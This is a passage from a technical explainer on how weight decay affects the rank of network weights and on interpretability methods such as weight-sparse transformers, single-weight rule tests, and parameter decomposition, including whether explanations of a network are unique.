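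The amount of training could explain part of the disagreement about the default. AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, so the total decay depends on $\lambda$ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With the published settings, this quantity is about 5.6 for Kobayashi and colleagues' language models at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only 0.3 for these OLMo-2 models. Without gradients, decay would reduce the weights to 0.4% of their initial size in the first case and 73% in the second.

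However, the released OLMo-2-1B model, which trained on about 144 times as much data, is also nearly full rank. Han and colleagues conclude that longer training alone does not lower the rank. Their own OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter had a lower rank at weight decay 0.1 than the shorter runs or the released model. They suspect this was due to the learning rate schedule, which kept the rate constant for much of training in those runs instead of lowering it gradually.

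OLMo-2 also has a different architecture. It normalizes its queries and keys before comparing them, so the product of the query and key weight matrices doesn't determine the attention scores, and the nuclear-norm argument doesn't directly apply. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that when normalization makes the output insensitive to a matrix's scale, L2 decay changes only the matrix's overall size, not the ratios between its singular values. But query and key normalization can't explain why the value–output product, which has no such normalization between its factors, was even closer to full rank.

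Han and colleagues also found that lower rank can accompany better performance. At 20 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.6 gave the OLMo-2 models their lowest validation loss. At 140, the default decay gave the lowest loss, 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Yet the models with more decay did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Lower rank may have contributed, but stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made information in the models' internal activity easier to extract. The experiments don't separate these effects.

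### Penalizing singular values directly

In a transformer's feed-forward layers, a nonlinear function separates the weight matrices, so they don't combine into a linear product. For a single matrix, weight decay resembles ridge regression. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) replaces it with a decay step based on the nuclear norm of each matrix. Each optimizer step produces a candidate matrix with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, and the method then subtracts $\eta\lambda\,UV^\top$ from it. This lowers every singular value by $\eta\lambda$, whereas ordinary decay multiplies each one by about $1 - \eta\lambda$.

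Suppose $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.01. Ordinary decay removes 0.1% of each, while spectral decay removes 0.1% of the larger and 10% of the smaller. In practice, a fast approximation of $UV^\top$ avoids computing the singular value decomposition at every step.

Andriianov and colleagues measure the result with the *effective rank*, which takes each singular value's share $p_i$ of the total and computes

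$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

This equals $r$ when all $r$ singular values are equal and is lower when they are not. In the example with five singular values, it is 2.6 for the product of factors and 4.4 for the single matrix.

In a LLaMA-style model with 257 million parameters, spectral decay with $\lambda = 0.7$ lowered the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. Both changes are relative to training without decay, so they don't measure how ordinary decay affects the rank.

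The compression results do include ordinary decay. Storing an $m\times n$ matrix as two factors of rank $r$ takes $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$, so a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix becomes smaller only if $r$ is below 640. At 500 million parameters, Andriianov and colleagues allowed a validation loss up to 4% above that of the best uncompressed model. Within that limit, they could compress a model trained with spectral decay 1.89-fold, but one trained with ordinary decay only 1.14-fold.

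So ordinary decay left most of the matrices too close to full rank for much compression, as we would expect from a penalty that shrinks all singular values in proportion. This is consistent with the results of Kobayashi and colleagues, who measured products. Balanced factors have more even singular values than their product, even when the product has low effective rank. For example, if a product has singular values 1 and 0.01, each balanced factor has singular values 1 and 0.1.

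Another experiment trained a network on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, with 60% of the labels replaced at random. Final test accuracy was 45.7% with no decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 63.6% with spectral decay. Here, favoring low rank helped the network avoid memorizing wrong labels, but shrinking the weights in proportion to their size did not.

The optimizer also affects the rank. With the same ordinary decay of 0.1, Muon and SOAP, two optimizers that use the matrix structure of the weights, produced higher effective ranks than the others tested. Spectral decay could lower the rank under Muon too, but the validation loss rose steeply. We therefore can't predict the rank in a trained transformer from the decay coefficient alone.

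## Can single weights or components of a deep network be read as coefficients?

Some weights and components of a deep network can be read as coefficients, but in a weaker sense than in regression. Researchers have tried to get readable units by training networks in which nearly all weights are zero, and by splitting the weights of existing networks into components that are each needed on only a few inputs. Both methods yield units that people can describe in a short phrase, but the descriptions mostly cover when a unit matters and leave out its sign and size. Also, when researchers decomposed the same language model twice, the two sets of components differed a lot.

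### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every AdamW step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This procedure fixes the number of zeros in advance, whereas Deep Weight Factorization gets its zeros from weight decay.

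The motivation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a dense network packs the computations of a much larger sparse network into its neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several unrelated computations. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce weights.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest part of the network that still reached a given loss when everything else was frozen at its average activation. They measured the size of this *circuit* by counting the nonzero weights that connect its parts. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on the training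 text.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Other circuits are harder to isolate. A circuit that counts nested brackets uses six channels, but 283 connections link those channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

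Sparsity also reduces capability. For a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights meant smaller circuits but a higher loss. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and a lower loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a "terrible cost". In return, the interactions are certain to be sparse, if one accepts neurons and channels as the units.

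### What a count of nonzero weights can fix

The number of nonzero weights, like the L1 norm, depends on the coordinate axes, so it rules out most rotations. The diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1 has diagonal factors with four nonzero weights in total. After the 45-degree rotation of the hidden units, they have eight.

Rescaling also doesn't change the count, unlike the L1 and L2 norms, because multiplying by a nonzero number never creates or removes a zero. So rescaling an attention layer's query and key weights in opposite directions, as in Kim's audits, leaves every zero in place. Gao and colleagues also point out that the learned scales in their normalization layers can be folded into the next weight matrix without changing the count.

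So a sparse network can have a definite pattern of connections even though the weight on each connection is partly a convention. The sign is also a convention in the string circuit, where flipping the signs of both the copied value and the weights applied to it does not change the output.

The training procedure is more sensitive to the scale of the weights than the count is. It compares sizes within each matrix, so it keeps more of a neuron's incoming weights when they happen to be large.

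Even the pattern can be ambiguous. Take the symmetric matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and write it as a product of two $2\times2$ factors with as few nonzero weights as possible. Each factor must be invertible, so it has at least two. If one has exactly two, it only permutes and rescales, and the other needs all four. If neither has two, both have at least three. The minimum is therefore six, and several factorizations reach it. With $W$ as the first layer and the identity as the second, each hidden unit mixes both inputs and affects one output. In the opposite order, each hidden unit reads one input and affects both outputs. Both networks are as sparse as possible, but a diagram of their connections would suggest different mechanisms.

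### Describing when a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They call a weight interpretable if a short rule predicts the inputs on which it matters. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change at each position in a collection of text.
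2. Show a language model the passages where the predictions change most, and have it write 100 candidate rules as short Python functions.
3. Score each rule by putting the weight back only where the rule holds, and then only where it doesn't.
4. Test the best rule on text that played no part in writing or choosing it.

Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss by 9, the rule's *recovery* is 90%. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss by 1, the *inverse* is 10%. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 75%, its inverse is at most 25%, and it holds at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes the rule "always", which would otherwise score perfectly.

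For one weight in the sparse Python model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". The rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

The table shows the share of sampled nonzero feed-forward weights that passed. The robust test uses ten separate samples of new text. The average score must exceed the threshold and be reliably higher than that of an uninterpretable weight.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Robust test |
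|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they have the same architecture. The dense models' low scores also depend more on chance. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia.

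The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the percentages. Using a different language model to write the rules shifted the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but left the ranking unchanged. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as trivially interpretable, and so conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have explanations. In a network that is 99% zeros, this would be true even if none of the nonzero weights could be explained.

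### How this differs from a coefficient

Unlike regression coefficients, the rules in this test don't give the size or direction of an effect. Suppose a linear model predicts $\beta x$, and the input $x$ is nonzero only on Mondays. If the coefficient improves the predictions, removing it makes them worse only on Mondays. The rule "it is Monday" would pass whether $\beta$ is 0.5, 50 or −3. The rule describes when the input is nonzero, which we could have learned without fitting a model.

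In a network, such a rule is more informative, because the network itself computes the input to a weight. One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Separate rules link different weights to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, a division that the neuron's overall activity doesn't reveal. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that knowing when a weight is active isn't enough to know what it computes.

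One advantage of the test over reading the weight's value is that setting a weight to zero has the same effect before and after a function-preserving rescaling, so a rule that passes before rescaling also passes afterwards. The gradient scores in Kim's audits were not invariant to such rescaling.

The test may also underestimate the share of weights with a simple role. Most of the rules check a single token, and few cover more than two or three neighboring ones. A weight that matters only inside an unfinished string would probably fail the test, even though a programmer could describe its role in a few words.

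### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar sparse models and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits. But the pruning algorithm could also find circuits for behavior that the model doesn't have. In one test, the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

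Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders in the pruning data, so a circuit could use either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The data couldn't distinguish these rules, which is the same problem that identical columns cause.

The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences with two names of the *same* gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

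Drori blames the pruning algorithm rather than sparse training. In a comment on the post, a developer of parameter decomposition suggests a mechanism: in a large network, one can choose parts to remove whose effects cancel in the way needed to produce the right answer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this particular problem by testing one weight at a time in an intact network.

### Splitting weights into components

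*Parameter decomposition* writes the weights of an ordinary dense network as a sum of components. A component can involve many neurons or even several layers, so it doesn't have to follow the network's own coordinates. Many different sets of components add up to the same weights, so the method needs further criteria to choose among them.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use three criteria for splitting a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights. For any given input, the few components with the largest estimated influence must reproduce the network's output without the others. Each component should also be simple, which the method encourages by penalizing the sum of $\sigma^p$ over the component's singular values, with $p$ below 1. Weight decay creates the same low-rank penalty in deep linear networks,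 but here it applies to each component separately.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Its $2\times5$ weight matrix should split into five components, one for each column, because an input with one active feature uses only one column. The singular value decomposition can't produce these five components, since a matrix of this size has at most two nonzero singular values. The method recovered the directions of the columns almost perfectly, but the components were about 0.89 times the right length. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity penalty is partly responsible, which would make this shortening similar to the lasso's shrinkage.

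### A penalty on use instead of size

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removes the penalty on the components' weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components $u_cv_c^\top$, each of which reads from the input direction $v_c$ and writes to the output direction $u_c$. The number of components can exceed the matrix's rank.

For each input $x$, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every component. Training then replaces the weight matrix with

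$$\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^\top, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn at random between } g_c(x) \text{ and } 1,$$

and requires the output to stay the same. A component with importance 1 always stays at full strength. One with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the output must not depend on it. The penalty that takes the lasso's place is

$$\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p,$$

averaged over inputs. It charges for each component that an input needs, whatever the size of the component's weights. Without a reason to shrink them, the components in the toy networks had 0.99 to 1.03 times the right length.

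The random strengths guard against cancellation. Suppose two components contribute +3 and −3 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so testing only their joint removal could make both seem unimportant. But halving the first and keeping the second changes the output by 1.5, so both have to count as important.

The axes this penalty favors depend on the data. For example, suppose the matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and every input is either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. Each input needs only one component if each component reads one coordinate, but needs both if the components read the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. If the inputs are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ instead, the preference reverses. If inputs point in all directions, both decompositions need two components for almost every input, so the penalty favors neither. The lasso, by contrast, favors whichever axes the analyst used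 to write down the inputs.

The importances also don't depend on a linear network's hidden coordinates. If we replace $W_2W_1$ by $(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$, each component $u_cv_c^\top$ of $W_1$ becomes $(Gu_c)v_c^\top$, and each component of $W_2$ is multiplied on the right by $G^{-1}$. The factors $G^{-1}$ and $G$ cancel, so every partial sum computes the same function as before.

In a toy network with five features, separate runs recovered the same components. In another, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the older method and the newer one from Bushnaq and colleagues both found 100 components in the first layer. In the second layer, the older method again found 100, but the newer one found a single component of rank 50, whose rank-one pieces follow no particular axes because the network always uses them together. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older result came from a poorly chosen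 setting, but they hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect. Their own method also produced roughly 100 pieces when they made the penalty too strong.

### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The objective of *adversarial parameter decomposition* has five terms:

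- The output must stay the same when random amounts of the unimportant components are missing.
- It must also stay the same when an optimizer picks the most damaging amounts to remove.
- Each input should need few components.
- Components that are important very often incur an extra penalty.
- The part of each weight matrix that the components leave out should be small, and the network should never need it.

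The extra penalty for frequent use prevents unrelated components from merging. If two components write in the same direction $u$, their sum $u(v_1+v_2)^\top$ still has rank one, so they can merge into a single component. Suppose each is important on 100 tokens, with no overlap. Merging them leaves the total number of uses at 200, so the basic penalty stays the same. But the frequency penalty is $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a component with $n$ uses, so merging raises it from a total of 1,332 to 1,530.

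The decomposition used about 10,000 components, and on average 205 of them were important at each position in a text. Many have a recognizable role. In one attention layer, a key component is important on the word "it" and a query component is important on verbs like "is". Together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". Most query and key components are spread across all the heads in the layer, so studying one head at a time would have missed them.

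Pairs like this yield something close to a coefficient. If $u_qv_q^\top$ is a query component and $u_kv_k^\top$ a key component, their contribution to the attention score between tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$, before scaling, is

$$(v_q^\top x_i)\;\big(u_q^\top R\,u_k\big)\;(v_k^\top x_j),$$

where $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The middle factor works like a regression coefficient on the product of two derived inputs. Its size is arbitrary, though, like that of any single factor, so Bushnaq and colleagues multiply it by the lengths of $v_q$ and $v_k$. Its sign is arbitrary too, so they set it using the average activation of each component on tokens where that component matters. After these two steps, the number has a definite meaning for a given decomposition.

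The decomposition only roughly meets the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when random amounts of the unimportant components were removed, and to 2.94 when all of them were removed. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation, so the gap is larger than it looks. When an optimizer searched for a damaging removal, it did moderate harm with 20 steps but wrecked the model's predictions with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such removals wouldn't be desirable.

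### Whether separate runs find the same components

Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the model with different random starts. They matched each component in one run to the most similar component in the other, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average would be 1 for identical decompositions.

| What they compared | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that components read, $v_c$ | 0.52 | 0.13 |
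| Directions that components write to, $u_c$ | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole components, $u_cv_c^\top$ | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Whole components score lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. The agreement is far above the starting level, so the runs have something in common. But an average of 0.28 means a typical component from one run has no close counterpart in the other. We can't tell from the average whether some components recur almost exactly.

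The number of components in use was much more stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 when the maximum allowed was increased eightfold. By contrast, *transcoders*, which approximate a layer's computation with a separate, sparsely active network, used more units whenever more were available. However, transcoders with the usual layer-by-layer training agreed better between runs, with similarities of 0.61 and 0.81 for two types, though, as with the lasso's selections, repeatable results aren't necessarily faithful.

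Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. They think it may have a whole space of equally good ones.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to reduce the same ambiguity by using the network's activations. They learn sparse features that reconstruct the activations, and tie each weight component to one feature so that the component is active only when that feature is. The active components must reproduce the weight matrix's output on real text.

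Cao and colleagues drop the requirement that the components add up to the original matrix. Directions that never occur in the activations therefore don't constrain the components, just as directions outside the row space don't constrain regression coefficients.

Training each matrix on its own output makes the method practical for larger models, up to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B, though the main comparisons cover one matrix per model. Interpretability was measured by asking a language model to pick the odd one out among several examples that activated one component and one example from a different component. In a matrix from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with this method's components and 20% of the time with those from adversarial parameter decomposition, which is no better than guessing. This shows that the method's components are more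 coherent, but a coherent component can still be one of many possible choices.

### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ruled out model size and imperfect search as causes of the ambiguity by using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1.

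They tested two common approaches. In the first, they looked for a circuit that reproduces the network's output, then labeled its neurons with logical operations. In the second, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its variables, including when their values were changed.

To see how labels can fail to be unique, consider a simpler network with inputs $a$ and $b$:

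$$h_1 = (a+b)_+, \qquad h_2 = (a+b-1)_+, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Two explanations of the hidden units are consistent with all four inputs. The natural one is that $h_1$ is positive when $a$ OR $b$ is 1, $h_2$ is positive when $a$ AND $b$ are 1, and the output is "OR but not AND". But $h_1$ also equals 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 or 2 otherwise, so we could instead say that $h_1$ already computes XOR and the output copies it.

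An intervention can distinguish the two explanations. Setting $h_1$ to 2 and $h_2$ to 0, a combination that no input produces, gives an output of 2, which counts as a 1. The first explanation predicts this, but the second predicts 0.

In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, interventions did not single out one explanation. Several circuits reproduced the network's behavior without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm also matched the network perfectly under interventions, and the same algorithm matched more than one part of the network. These explanations conflict because they assign different causal roles to the same neurons. Larger networks offer many more candidate explanations, so there is little reason to expect the same criteria to leave only one.

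One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only needs to predict a network's behavior or help someone change it. They also consider stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a single explanation.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss how to choose between rival explanations. They cite two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Their criteria include simplicity, success on data not used to construct the explanation, and being hard to adjust after a failed prediction.

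The circuit that counts nested brackets is a good example of success on new data. Gao and colleagues found that it averages a signal over all preceding tokens, so they predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits fail the same kind of test, because they predict errors that the full model usually doesn't make on same-gender sentences.
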